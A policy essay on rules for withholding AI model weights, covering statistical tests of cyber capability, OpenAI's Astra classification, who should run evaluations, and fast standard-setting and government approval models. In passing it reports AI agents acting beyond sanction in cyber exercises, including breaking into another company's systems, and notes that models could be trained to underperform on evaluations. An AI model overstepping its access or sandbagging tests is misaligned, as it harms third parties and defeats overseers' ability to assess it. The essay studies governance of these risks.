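A standard can require a developer to withhold a model's weights only if a test shows that the model is dangerous, or to withhold them unless the test rules that out. The choice matters most when there is little evidence. The table applies both rules to ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack, again with a 50% cut-off. The developer must withhold the weights under the first rule only if the whole 95% interval is above 50%, and may publish them under the second only if the whole interval is below 50%.

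| Successes in ten | Exact 95% interval | Act when danger is shown | Act when danger cannot be ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3–45% | Publish | Publish |
| 3 | 7–65% | Publish | Withhold |
| 6 | 26–88% | Publish | Withhold |
| 9 | 55–99.7% | Withhold | Withhold |

The two rules lead to different decisions for every result from two to eight successes. The first rule also rewards developers for testing less. If a developer made only five attempts and the model succeeded every time, the interval would still start at 48%, so the developer could publish. Under the second rule, a developer whose model failed all five attempts would have to test more before publishing. Neither rule helps if the developer makes little effort to bring out the model's abilities, since extra attempts with poor tools only make a misleading score more precise.

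OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of the cautious rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and expanded its testing of safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

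OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the evidence it had by then. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 newer flaws, during which Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack widely used software without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

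Outside evidence was less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so someone who wanted a lower classification could have argued that one browser and one operating system were too few to meet it.

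OpenAI keeps Astra's weights on its own servers, so it was not deciding whether to publish them. Under a rule that required proof before withholding weights, an open-weight developer in the same position could have published during the 25 days between the two announcements, and the September finding would have come too late to prevent it.

The general case for caution can be put as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, D the harm from publishing a dangerous model, and C the loss from withholding a harmless one until the next test. Withholding is the better choice when

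p × D > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C/(C + D).

If publishing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one, the developer should withhold any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The first harm is likely to be much larger than the second, because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish it.

This argument has limits. If another developer will publish an equally capable model within a few months, D should include only the extra harm in the meantime. Delaying a release can also do permanent damage, for example when a hospital is hacked through a flaw that a freely available model would have helped the hospital find. If "cannot be ruled out" has no numerical meaning, a cautious committee could block every release, because no test can prove that a model is harmless. The rule in the table avoids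 this by stating how strong the evidence of safety has to be.

Caution also does less harm with hosted models than with published weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Such interruptions are annoying, but customers can still use the model. A developer that withholds weights can't offer a similar compromise to people who need to run the model on their own machines, so a false alarm hurts an open-weight developer more.

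### Who should run the test

The developer knows the model best and can retrain it, give it the best tools and start testing before anyone else has access. It also has the most to gain from a low score. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group reviews the results and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities only if OpenAI considers it warranted. The Astra decision shows that a company can reach an inconvenient verdict about its own model, but this is less reassuring when the company's business depends on publishing weights.

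An outside evaluator is more independent, though how much more depends on its contract. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual refusals and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR changed none of its conclusions because of their review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR told readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. An evaluator that judges whether a model has crossed a weights threshold should be free to publish its verdict, even if technical details stay secret.

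A government center has no product to sell and can use classified information. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study how a model might help with nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Government testers can still make mistakes. AISI reported unsanctioned behavior by AI agents in one of its own cyber exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation in July. Any organization that tests dangerous models therefore needs secure facilities as well as good tests, which will rule out many small evaluators.

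An industry body could buy those facilities once and test every member's model with the same effort. SAFA's planners have not decided whether it should run tests. A good reason to hesitate is that its members compete, so a developer would be handing an unreleased model to an organization its rivals help control.

The developer should probably test first, using the common method, and an accredited evaluator should then repeat the important tests and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The industry body should choose the evaluator and pay it from members' fees, because if developers chose their own, evaluators with a reputation for leniency would get more work. Government specialists could run the tests that need classified knowledge.

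### Retests and disputes

Each verdict should apply to one version of a model. Mythos Preview's results rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 between two versions with the same name, so a developer should not be able to test an early version and publish a later one. OpenAI already treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, even for a model it has tested before. A pass should also expire after a few months, because attackers' tools improve. The developer of a withheld model can ask for another test when the annex changes or defenses get better.

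Frequent retesting also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Under the cautious rule, a model that finishes the simulated attack exactly half the time has about a 1% chance of passing a ten-attempt test. A developer that could secretly run the test 65 times would have an even chance of at least one pass. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began. An industry body could likewise require developers to register each test in advance and count every attempt.

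Some developers will dispute the result anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the official harness, which did not keep the model's reasoning or condense long conversations. OpenAI's point about what its model could do was reasonable, but it also wanted a higher score. Under a weights threshold, a developer would instead want a low score, and would complain that the testers had given its model unrealistic help.

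Reviewers who took no part in the original test should settle such complaints from its full records. They could check whether the testers followed the annex, whether the marking was correct, and whether an attacker could realistically obtain the same tools. If they order another run, they should add its results to the first set unless the first test was faulty. When two testers disagree, as Irregular and OpenAI's experts partly did over Astra, the reviewers should not simply average the results, because one attack that experts have confirmed is good evidence that the model can carry it out, even if another team failed with a different set-up.

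The developer should not publish the weights during the review, since doing so would make the outcome irrelevant. Competitors that sell hosted models would then have a reason to prolong the review, so the reviewers need a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If the evidence is still unclear by then, the rule for unclear results should apply, and the developer can return with a better test.

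## Which quicker procedures exist, and what do they give up?

Reviewers with a 30-day deadline can settle a dispute about one model's result, but replacing a test that no longer works for any model requires a change to the standard. Several rule-writing bodies can make such changes in weeks or months, mostly by consulting fewer people or postponing part of the decision.

### A grid standard in 77 days

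In April 2013 attackers hit an electrical substation in California. No customers lost power, but NERC thought the attack serious enough to alert the whole industry and help run briefings in 13 cities. It began writing a binding standard only after FERC ordered it to produce one within 90 days. That order came on 7 March 2014, almost 11 months after the attack.

The order already outlined the standard that became CIP-014. Companies would have to identify their critical substations, assess the threats to them and write a security plan, and an outside party would check their work. NERC's Standards Committee then waived the normal comment and voting periods, according to NERC's petition to FERC (NERC, 2014).

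| Step | Ordinary period | CIP-014 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the request | 30 days | 7 days, 21 to 28 March |
| Comments on the first draft | 45 days, with voting in the last 10 | 15 days from 10 April, with voting in the last 5 |
| Final ballot | 10 days | 5 days, 1 to 5 May |

The first draft won 82% of the weighted vote. NERC's *Ballot Results* (2014) show almost 86% for the final version, on which 421 of the 455 registered voters took part. Only the segment for small electricity users voted against it, by four votes to two. NERC's board adopted the standard on 13 May, and NERC filed it on 23 May, 77 days after the order and 13 days before the deadline.

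The shorter periods explain only part of this speed. FERC had already decided that there would be a rule and roughly what it would require, which people often spend months arguing about in NERC's ordinary projects. According to NERC's staff, the average time from the first presentation of a request to the start of drafting rose from about four months for projects begun in 2016 to about nine months for those begun in 2019. In one project on cold weather, the request took a year and the standard itself took only about eight months.

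CIP-014 was also a small project. Eight people drafted it, and it was expected to bind the owners of fewer than 500 of the country's 55,000 larger substations, according to SecureIDNews' *New regulations put utilities on the clock for physical security improvements*. The team took its criteria for choosing which substations to examine from an existing cybersecurity standard. A threshold for withholding weights would also bind few companies, but its drafters could copy less from standards that have already been tested.

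The rest of the process was slower. FERC approved the standard on 20 November, 181 days after NERC filed it, and under NERC's plan it did not take effect until October 2015. The standard covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability", but FERC objected in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) that "widespread" was undefined. An owner could read the word narrowly and leave a critical substation off its list. FERC ordered NERC to remove the word or clarify it.

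NERC filed a corrected version in May 2015, and FERC approved it on 14 July, according to Electric Reliability Blog's *FERC Approves Reliability Standard CIP-014-2* (2015). The correction removed one word and took 236 days, three times as long as writing the standard.

A comment period longer than the 15 days allowed might not have helped. NERC had chosen the word on purpose, to exclude substations whose loss would matter only locally, and more than 400 voters had seen it. Some companies disliked it. Pepco, a utility, told FERC that the word was ambiguous and would leave companies open to "second-guessing" by auditors. But the reviewer that forced the change was outside the industry, and SAFA's current plan has no such reviewer.

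### NERC's break with ANSI and its new ballot

A waiver speeds up one standard, but NERC has also been trying to speed up all of them. In 2022 its staff proposed ending its accreditation by ANSI, arguing that ANSI's procedures suit voluntary standards, whereas NERC has to write binding ones and answer FERC's orders. Some of the rules NERC followed were meant for organizations that submit standards to ANSI for approval, which NERC had never done.

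NERC (2023) recorded 61 sets of responses to the proposal from about 86 companies. In an unsigned comment on the trade site Energy Central (*Standard Processes Manual Revisions to Address SPSEG Recommendations*), someone who had worked under ANSI procedures since 1995 wrote that they saw no point in leaving a system that hundreds of organizations use effectively. The comment offers no data, but NERC has saved little time since it dropped the requirement in 2023, which gives the objection some support.

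NERC lost an outside check on its procedures when it lost ANSI accreditation, but it still has others. Federal law requires it to give notice, take comments and balance interests, and FERC must approve changes to its rules. An AI body without a supervisor would have neither safeguard, so accreditation would matter more to it than it did to NERC.

The overhaul that NERC's board accepted in February 2026 goes further. A technical committee will review and rank requests twice a year, and drafting teams will draw on pools of experts. The biggest change is to the vote. A standing body of around 24 members will replace the large pool of voters that forms for each standard, according to Curry in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* The aim is to learn the industry's objections before the vote, so that the ballot only confirms an agreement.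 NERC (2025) had also listed a notice-and-comment process as an option alongside the standing body.

Some utilities fear that NERC will now write standards quickly and then have to revise them. They also complain that their experts will face more early reviews with less time for each, and that 24 people can't supply the range of views that hundreds did. It is too early to know if they are right. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NERC was still taking comments on the detailed rule changes in June 2026.

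SAFA would gain little from copying the smaller ballot, because it will probably have few members. The twice-yearly intake could do harm, because a report that a test has failed might wait almost six months before anyone considered it, which is longer than the four months by which open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. NERC's plan includes separate expedited routes for urgent projects, and an AI body would probably need its urgent route far more often than its regular one.

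### Fire codes with temporary amendments

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes model codes for fire safety and electrical wiring that many American states and cities adopt as law. It usually revises each code every three to five years. If a problem can't wait, the NFPA can issue a tentative interim amendment, which changes the code until the next edition.

The technical committee responsible for the code votes separately on whether the change is technically sound and whether it is an emergency. Each vote requires a three-quarters majority of the committee's voting members. An emergency can be an error in the published text or a hazard that nobody knew about when the committee wrote the code. The public can comment, and the NFPA's Standards Council then decides whether to issue the amendment. The procedure usually takes months.

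An interim amendment skips the NFPA's full cycle of public proposals, public comments and a vote by the wider membership, but it expires with the current edition. The NFPA automatically treats it as a proposal for the next edition, where it must pass the full procedure like any other change to stay in force.

An AI body could copy the two votes and the automatic expiry, but it would need a shorter cycle. An amendment issued early in a three-year edition can last almost three years, while FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated in 14 months.

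### Shorter certificates, in steps

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, small files that an issuer signs after checking who controls the site. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and browser makers, writes the rules for these certificates. Members discuss a proposal for at least seven days, then have seven days to vote. A 30-day review follows, in which members can declare patents that the new rule would involve. A change can pass in about six weeks.

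In January 2025 an Apple employee proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The discussion lasted nine weeks rather than one. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted for the change in April, none voted against and five abstained, while all four browser makers supported it. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers', so neither group can outvote the other. The rule took effect on 16 May (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025), 108 days after the discussion opened.

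*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the stages of the cut. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The sponsors admitted it was "functionally impossible" to foresee every effect, because the change reaches far beyond the Forum's members. They wanted to give everyone early notice and leave time to change course. If the members can't agree on anything further, the limit will still fall on this schedule.

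TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, thought the last step "too drastic". In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that some websites might fail to automate their renewals and give up secure connections. A voluntary AI body has the same problem, since a developer that finds the next step too strict can leave.

The 108-day figure also understates how long the decision took, because the Forum had been arguing about shorter certificate lifetimes for years. It considered similar proposals in 2017 and 2019. The sponsors of the 2019 proposal complained that issuers, as an industry, had made "no efforts" to deal with the risks to users (CA/Browser Forum, 2019). Issuers voted that proposal down, and in 2020 Apple imposed much the same limit by having its own products reject longer-lived certificates.

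The issuers knew in 2025 that refusing might not protect them. Nobody has that kind of power over a developer that publishes weights, because people can download and run them without going through a gatekeeper. The companies that host popular downloads could refuse to host some models, but copies would still circulate elsewhere.

### Europe's code without a ballot

The European Union used a different shortcut for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The AI Act provided for a code of practice to explain how developers could meet its requirements until formal standards were ready. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting.

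Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The first full meeting was on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts for comment, then the final code on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after that meeting and ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. On 1 August the Commission and the board of member states' representatives judged the code adequate. By comparison, the European committee writing standards for high-risk systems missed its own deadline that autumn.

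Participants commented on the text, and the chairs decided what to change without holding a vote. This avoided the long delays that voting can bring, because no company could hold up the text by refusing to agree. But it also meant that nobody had agreed to be bound by the result. Each developer could choose whether to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The chairs also avoided the hardest part of setting a threshold, which is agreeing on a common cut-off. Under the safety chapter, each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. I doubt that nine months would have been enough to agree on a common cut-off.

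Under the Act, the Commission could write common rules itself if the code was not ready or not adequate by 2 August 2025. This threat was useful because a company that disliked a draft could no longer count on delay to avoid rules, and had to compare the draft with whatever the Commission might impose. The Act is vaguer about revision. It requires the AI Office to encourage updates "as appropriate" but sets no date for the next one.

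### Parts an AI body could borrow

The obvious arrangement to borrow is a small technical committee that controls the test annex, including the cut-off. The body's members would lose their vote on details that can decide whether they may publish a model, so they should keep the power to approve who sits on the committee and to set limits it can't cross, such as the level that independent experts consider dangerous.

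The committee also needs a rule for when it may act quickly. The NFPA has its committee vote on whether there is an emergency, but in AI a company may have a financial stake in the result. A measured trigger is harder to dispute, such as the one in the draft annex for cyberattacks, which calls for a review when any model solves 36 of the annex's 40 tasks. A fixed trigger would miss unexpected dangers, such as a new retraining method that makes weak models dangerous, so an independent evaluator should also be able to start the process.

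If an AI body temporarily relaxes its cut-off, members can publish models during those months, and the weights remain available after the rule expires. This is a serious weakness that temporary rules don't have in fire codes, where builders can return to the old practice once the NFPA lets a bad amendment expire. The quick procedure should therefore be able to tighten the rule, but relaxing it should take a full vote. A replacement test can tighten or relax the rule, because a model that fails the old test may pass the new one. The committee can partly offset this risk by giving a temporary test a wider safety margin. If experts place the dangerous level at 20 tasks, the temporary cut-off might be 5 and the permanent one 10.

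Scheduled tightening works better for the test conditions than for the cut-off, because attackers' resources grow fairly predictably, while the level of ability that makes a cyberattack dangerous doesn't fall on a yearly schedule. The annex could double the number of attempts per task each year. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a certain task on each independent attempt would then be more likely each year to solve it at least once.

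| Year | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 39% |
| Second | 200 | 63% |
| Third | 400 | 87% |

The same model looks much more capable in the third year, as it would to an attacker who could make the extra attempts. Developers would know the schedule in advance and could plan releases around it, which is mostly good but also gives them a reason to publish just before each step.

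Fixed review dates are easy to adopt, but a committee can meet on the date, agree that the test is imperfect and postpone the decision. The date only puts pressure on members to decide if failing to do so has a consequence.

It is hard to decide what should happen when a test stops working and the body has not agreed on a replacement. If the restriction ends, developers that want to publish their weights can get their way by blocking any replacement. If the body freezes publication at the level of the last approved model, companies that only host their models have a reason to block a replacement instead. If the old test stays in force, it might remain for years even though it no longer works.

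A better default is to let someone without a stake decide. The Commission had that role in Europe. NERC's board has it for standards that FERC orders, and a similar rule has applied since 2023 to standards that the board orders on its own initiative. An AI body could give an independent panel 30 days to choose among the remaining proposals. Farrell and Simcoe's model suggests agreeing to this before anyone has a proposal to defend.

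### One saturated test on two timetables

Suppose the body has adopted the draft cyber annex, with 40 tasks and a cut-off of 10, and a new model saturates the test by solving 38 of them. The table compares an ordinary ballot with a temporary rule. The ordinary column uses NERC's required periods for a draft that needs three ballots and a final ballot, plus six months of drafting and two 30-day gaps for rewriting. The temporary column uses CIP-014's 15-day comment period and five-day final ballot, and an automatic expiry like the NFPA's. The other durations are my assumptions.

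| Step | Ordinary ballot | Temporary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the score | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Outside evaluator confirms it | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Members comment on the request | Days 14–44 | Skipped |
| Experts prepare new tasks and a cut-off | Days 44–224 | Days 14–44, using reserve tasks |
| Comments, rewriting and votes | Days 224–389 | Days 44–64 |
| New cut-off applies | Day 389 | Day 64 |
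| Rule lapses unless members confirm it | No expiry | Day 429 |

If time horizons double every four months, they grow about ninefold before the ordinary ballot finishes, but by less than 50% before the temporary rule applies. An ordinary revision could easily produce a test that new models have already outgrown.

Faster voting accounts for only about half of the time saved. The other 150 days come from having spare tasks ready. If the experts had to write new ones, the temporary rule would start on day 214 instead of day 64. The body has to pay for the spare tasks before it knows whether it will need them. It also has to keep them secret, since a developer that saw them could train a model to do badly on them.

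If members begin the ordinary revision on the same day as the temporary one, they can finish it on day 389, 40 days before the temporary rule expires. A six-month rule would expire around day 247, during the first comment period on its permanent replacement, and the body would have to renew it or go back to the saturated test. A longer term avoids this but gives members less reason to hurry.

Delay poses less danger in this example because the old cut-off still applies and nobody can publish a model that exceeds it, though it hurts open-weight developers whose models are harmless. Delay would be much more dangerous if the test were underestimating the danger of models. Suppose a cheap new retraining method lets attackers do serious damage with models that score only 8. Members could lawfully publish such models for more than a year under the ordinary timetable. The committee could instead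 lower the cut-off within about five weeks, since it would not need new tasks.

### Scrutiny and expiry

Quicker procedures leave people less time to notice mistakes. A small open-weight developer might not have anyone free to study a technical draft within 15 days, while a large company can assign a team to it, so short deadlines favor the strongest members. An error in the annex could also do more harm than the one in CIP-014, because a loophole might allow a release that no later correction could undo.

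The body could hear most objections to a new test before any emergency if it let members and outsiders examine the method for building and marking tests. Only the particular tasks would then be new in an emergency. The body could also require a second evaluator to try the temporary test on several existing models before the vote. This would take days or weeks and would probably catch more mistakes than another month of written comments, since some faults only appear when somebody runs the test. It would not catch a cut-off that favors the companies that chose it, so the outside reviewer that CIP-014 had is still worth copying.

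The other common objection is that temporary rules become permanent. For example, Congress set 16 US surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Once officials have built their work around a power, they can argue that losing it would be dangerous, and few politicians want the blame if the officials turn out to be right. A safety committee would face the same pressure each time a strict threshold was about to lapse.

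A good temporary test should become permanent, but only if the members choose it. The NFPA requires an amendment's supporters to win a full vote. An AI body could do the same and also bar its committee from reissuing substantially the same temporary rule. When the year ends, members would have to confirm the test, replace it or hand the choice to the independent panel.

In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy proposes that any compulsory AI self-regulatory regime should end after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. He wants the regulatory body to prove that it has improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest labs. This is a sensible check on the body's powers, but five years is far too long to wait to revise its tests, and a lapse would remove the good rules along with the bad ones.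 If a restriction on publishing weights lapsed for even a few weeks, someone could release a model that the next Congress would have wanted withheld.

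## What does a government supervisor have to approve?

NERC wrote its standard on protecting substations in 77 days, and FERC then took 181 days to approve it. A supervised AI body could face a similar wait every time it changed its threshold for withholding weights. The length of the wait would depend on the statute governing the body, and Congress has already taken two quite different approaches.

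### Approval by FERC and by the SEC

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires NERC to file every new or changed standard with FERC. FERC may approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it does not defer to NERC on a standard's effect on competition. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", as it did for substations, but it cannot put its own text into force.

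The section sets no deadline for approving a standard, though it gives FERC 90 days to decide whether a state's action conflicts with one. FERC took only about two months to approve the corrected substation standard. Under a similar law, an AI body would also need its government supervisor's approval before adopting a faster voting procedure, as NERC needs FERC's.

The SEC's deadlines come from section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. The SEC has 45 days from public notice of a proposed FINRA rule to approve it, reject it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend this period by another 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of the notice, or 240 with an extension. If it misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC needs a good reason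 to approve a rule in the first 30 days after the notice.

The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws and its own regulations, and must reject any other. This test is narrower than FERC's, because the SEC can't turn down a lawful rule just because it would have preferred a stricter one. But it can later "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, as Thomas points out.

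Some rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, including fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes. On 28 April 2026, for example, FINRA filed new fees for the period starting on 1 May. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026), on 15 May, 17 days after the change took effect. The SEC has 60 days from filing to suspend such a change. In 2021 it suspended changes to what exchanges charged for a data product called cToM, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

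These differences matter a great deal when a threshold needs frequent revision. Suppose an AI body adopts a temporary cut-off on day 64, as in the saturated cyber test example. The table adds a supervisor's review, assuming that the public gets notice on the day of filing and that time horizons double every four months.

| Kind of review | Length | New cut-off applies | Growth in horizons during review |
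|---|---|---|---|
| Effective on filing | None | Day 64 | None |
| SEC's usual minimum | 30 days | Day 94 | 1.2-fold |
| As long as FERC's first review of the substation standard | 181 days | Day 245 | 2.8-fold |
| SEC's maximum | 240 days | Day 304 | 3.9-fold |

A deadline is therefore worth copying, but automatic approval is risky. Automatically approving a stricter cut-off does little harm, but automatically approving a looser one lets members publish models that nobody in government has decided are safe. If the supervisor misses the deadline on a change that would let members publish more, the change should count as rejected.

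OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a similar default. It would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, but a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish in time. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. This default may be tolerable for a hosted model, but it would be a bad rule for weights, which nobody can recall if CAISI finishes late and finds a problem.

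### A request with a deadline

Thomas wants to combine the two statutes. The supervisor of an AI body could request a rule on a given subject, as FERC can, but with a statutory deadline. If the body didn't respond adequately, the supervisor could impose its own rule. Thomas argues that without that threat, the body's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

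He slightly overstates FERC's weakness when he writes that it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. Section 215 lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to make it comply with an order. FERC's orders seem to have some force, since NERC's board used its special power to carry out two of them after the ordinary process failed. But FERC would still have to keep sending back a standard it thought too weak, while an AI supervisor under Thomas's plan could replace the standard.

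In the earlier example, a cheap retraining method makes models dangerous at a score of 8, below the draft cyber cut-off of 10. The supervisor asks for a new cut-off within 30 days. Members whose next releases would score 8 argue for a cut-off of 9, and the body proposes it. The supervisor finds this inadequate and sets the cut-off at 4, half the dangerous level, which is the same ratio as in the original draft.

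This could still take most of a year if the supervisor began drafting its fallback only after rejecting the body's answer. The supervisor would save time by publishing the fallback with the request and taking comments on both during the same 30 days. Members would then know which fallback they faced if they failed to agree, so a developer that wants to keep publishing would gain little by holding out.

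The fallback could also discourage the body from setting limits itself. Members may prefer to let the government take the blame for an unpopular limit, or they may expect the supervisor to be more lenient than their own experts. Thomas would require public comment on the supervisor's requests, written reasons for its rules, limits on the subjects it can regulate, and court review. These are sensible protections against a supervisor that wants to take over the drafting, but a lawsuit can last longer than a test, so the statute should keep the stricter cut-off in force until the court decides.

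### Why a private body needs the government's approval

The Constitution probably forbids Congress from letting the body's rules bind everyone without government approval, even though that would save time. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give unsupervised governmental power to a private party. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two cases about coal.

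In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and their workers could agree on wages and hours that bound smaller producers. The Court objected that these were private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld an arrangement in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them.

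A rule on weights could resemble the one in *Carter Coal*. If companies that sell hosted models wrote a rule that bound a competitor that gives its weights away, they would be restricting a rival's main product. Government approval makes the arrangement much more like the one the Court accepted in 1940. Congress could also copy the part of section 215 that denies NERC any deference on competition.

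The approval that the doctrine requires need not take long. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's use of a private company to help run a telecommunications subsidy. The challengers complained that the agency merely rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court replied that it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A supervisor could therefore satisfy the doctrine by approving a well-prepared change to an AI test within days, but in so quick a review the supervisor might miss mistakes like the undefined word that FERC caught in the substation standard.

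Courts may also expect the supervisor to have the power to edit rules. In horse racing, a private body called the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority writes rules on doping and track safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC, unlike the SEC, could not rewrite the rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) says no conflict remains among the appeals courts over how the Authority makes rules.

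If other courts adopt the 2022 reasoning, a statute modeled on section 215 could be vulnerable, since FERC can only return a standard. Congress would also have trouble protecting a weights threshold by letting the supervisor tighten but never relax it. It would be safer to write the outer limit into the statute, for example by forbidding any rule that permits publication above the level experts consider dangerous. Congress would then be setting the limit, and the supervisor could edit freely within it.

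### Enforcement is still in dispute

The courts disagree about who may enforce such rules. The Fifth Circuit (June 2026) again ruled partly against the horseracing law, this time because the Authority can investigate, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission. The FTC can reverse a sanction later, but the court thought that was too late. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same system in December 2025, noting that the FTC reviews sanctions and could issue a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission first.

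Both sides asked the Supreme Court to step in, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September. The Department of Justice wants the Court to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold the other until it has decided that one.

The Department defends the system with the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and proposes a penalty, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. A trigger evaluation is much harder to check, because the draft cyber annex calls for retraining the model and making thousands of attempts. A supervisor without the staff or computers to repeat at least part of that work would have to trust the body's records, which would make its review weaker.

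According to a Cato Institute article, a federal appeals court found in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsion, which can end a broker's business. An order to keep a model's weights private is milder for a company that can still host the model, but it might be almost as serious for a developer whose business depends on publishing weights.

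If the body had to wait for the supervisor's approval before blocking a release, the developer could publish in the meantime. Congress could prevent this by banning publication until testing and any prompt government review were complete. The statute would then impose the waiting period, and the private body would advise on whether the weights should be released when it ended.

In *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas finds a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, because government lacks the developers' expertise and moves too slowly, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one that Washington runs alone. But he considers the argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers its supporters may not fully acknowledge. This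 summary is based on the paper's abstract, which Legal Theory Blog reprinted in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant federal authority to be appointed through a set process, which often includes Senate confirmation. FINRA's officials examine brokers and enforce federal law without having been appointed that way.

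If the courts accepted this, government approval of each rule would not be enough to save an AI body that also enforced the rules. That would be a large step for the courts, because it would threaten a system that has supervised brokers for decades. Letting the government choose most of the board might not help either. The Supreme Court treated the railroad company Amtrak as part of the government partly because the government appointed most of its directors, and a body that counts as governmental needs properly appointed officers.

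An AI body would be on the firmest ground if it drafted standards and ran tests, while a government official approved the standards and issued any order to stop a release.

### Which changes to the test annex need approval

Thomas's April proposal let an updated test take effect immediately, but by July he had concluded that the supervisor must approve all new rules. The two positions are compatible if replacing a test counts as applying a rule the supervisor has already approved, and the statute should specify when it does.

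If the annex were part of the standard, every change to it would probably need approval under section 215, because NERC must file any modification. The body could try to avoid this by keeping the tests in a separate document, but then private companies could change what the law forbids without the government's consent. Section 19 is a better starting point because it sorts changes by type. A version for weights might look like this.

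| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| A step in a schedule the supervisor has already approved, such as doubling the number of attempts each year | None |
| New tasks of equal difficulty | Effective on filing; supervisor can suspend within 60 days |
| A lower cut-off | Supervisor decides within five working days |
| A higher cut-off or an easier test | Full review; silence means rejection |
| New wording for the harm or the duty to withhold | Full review; silence means rejection |

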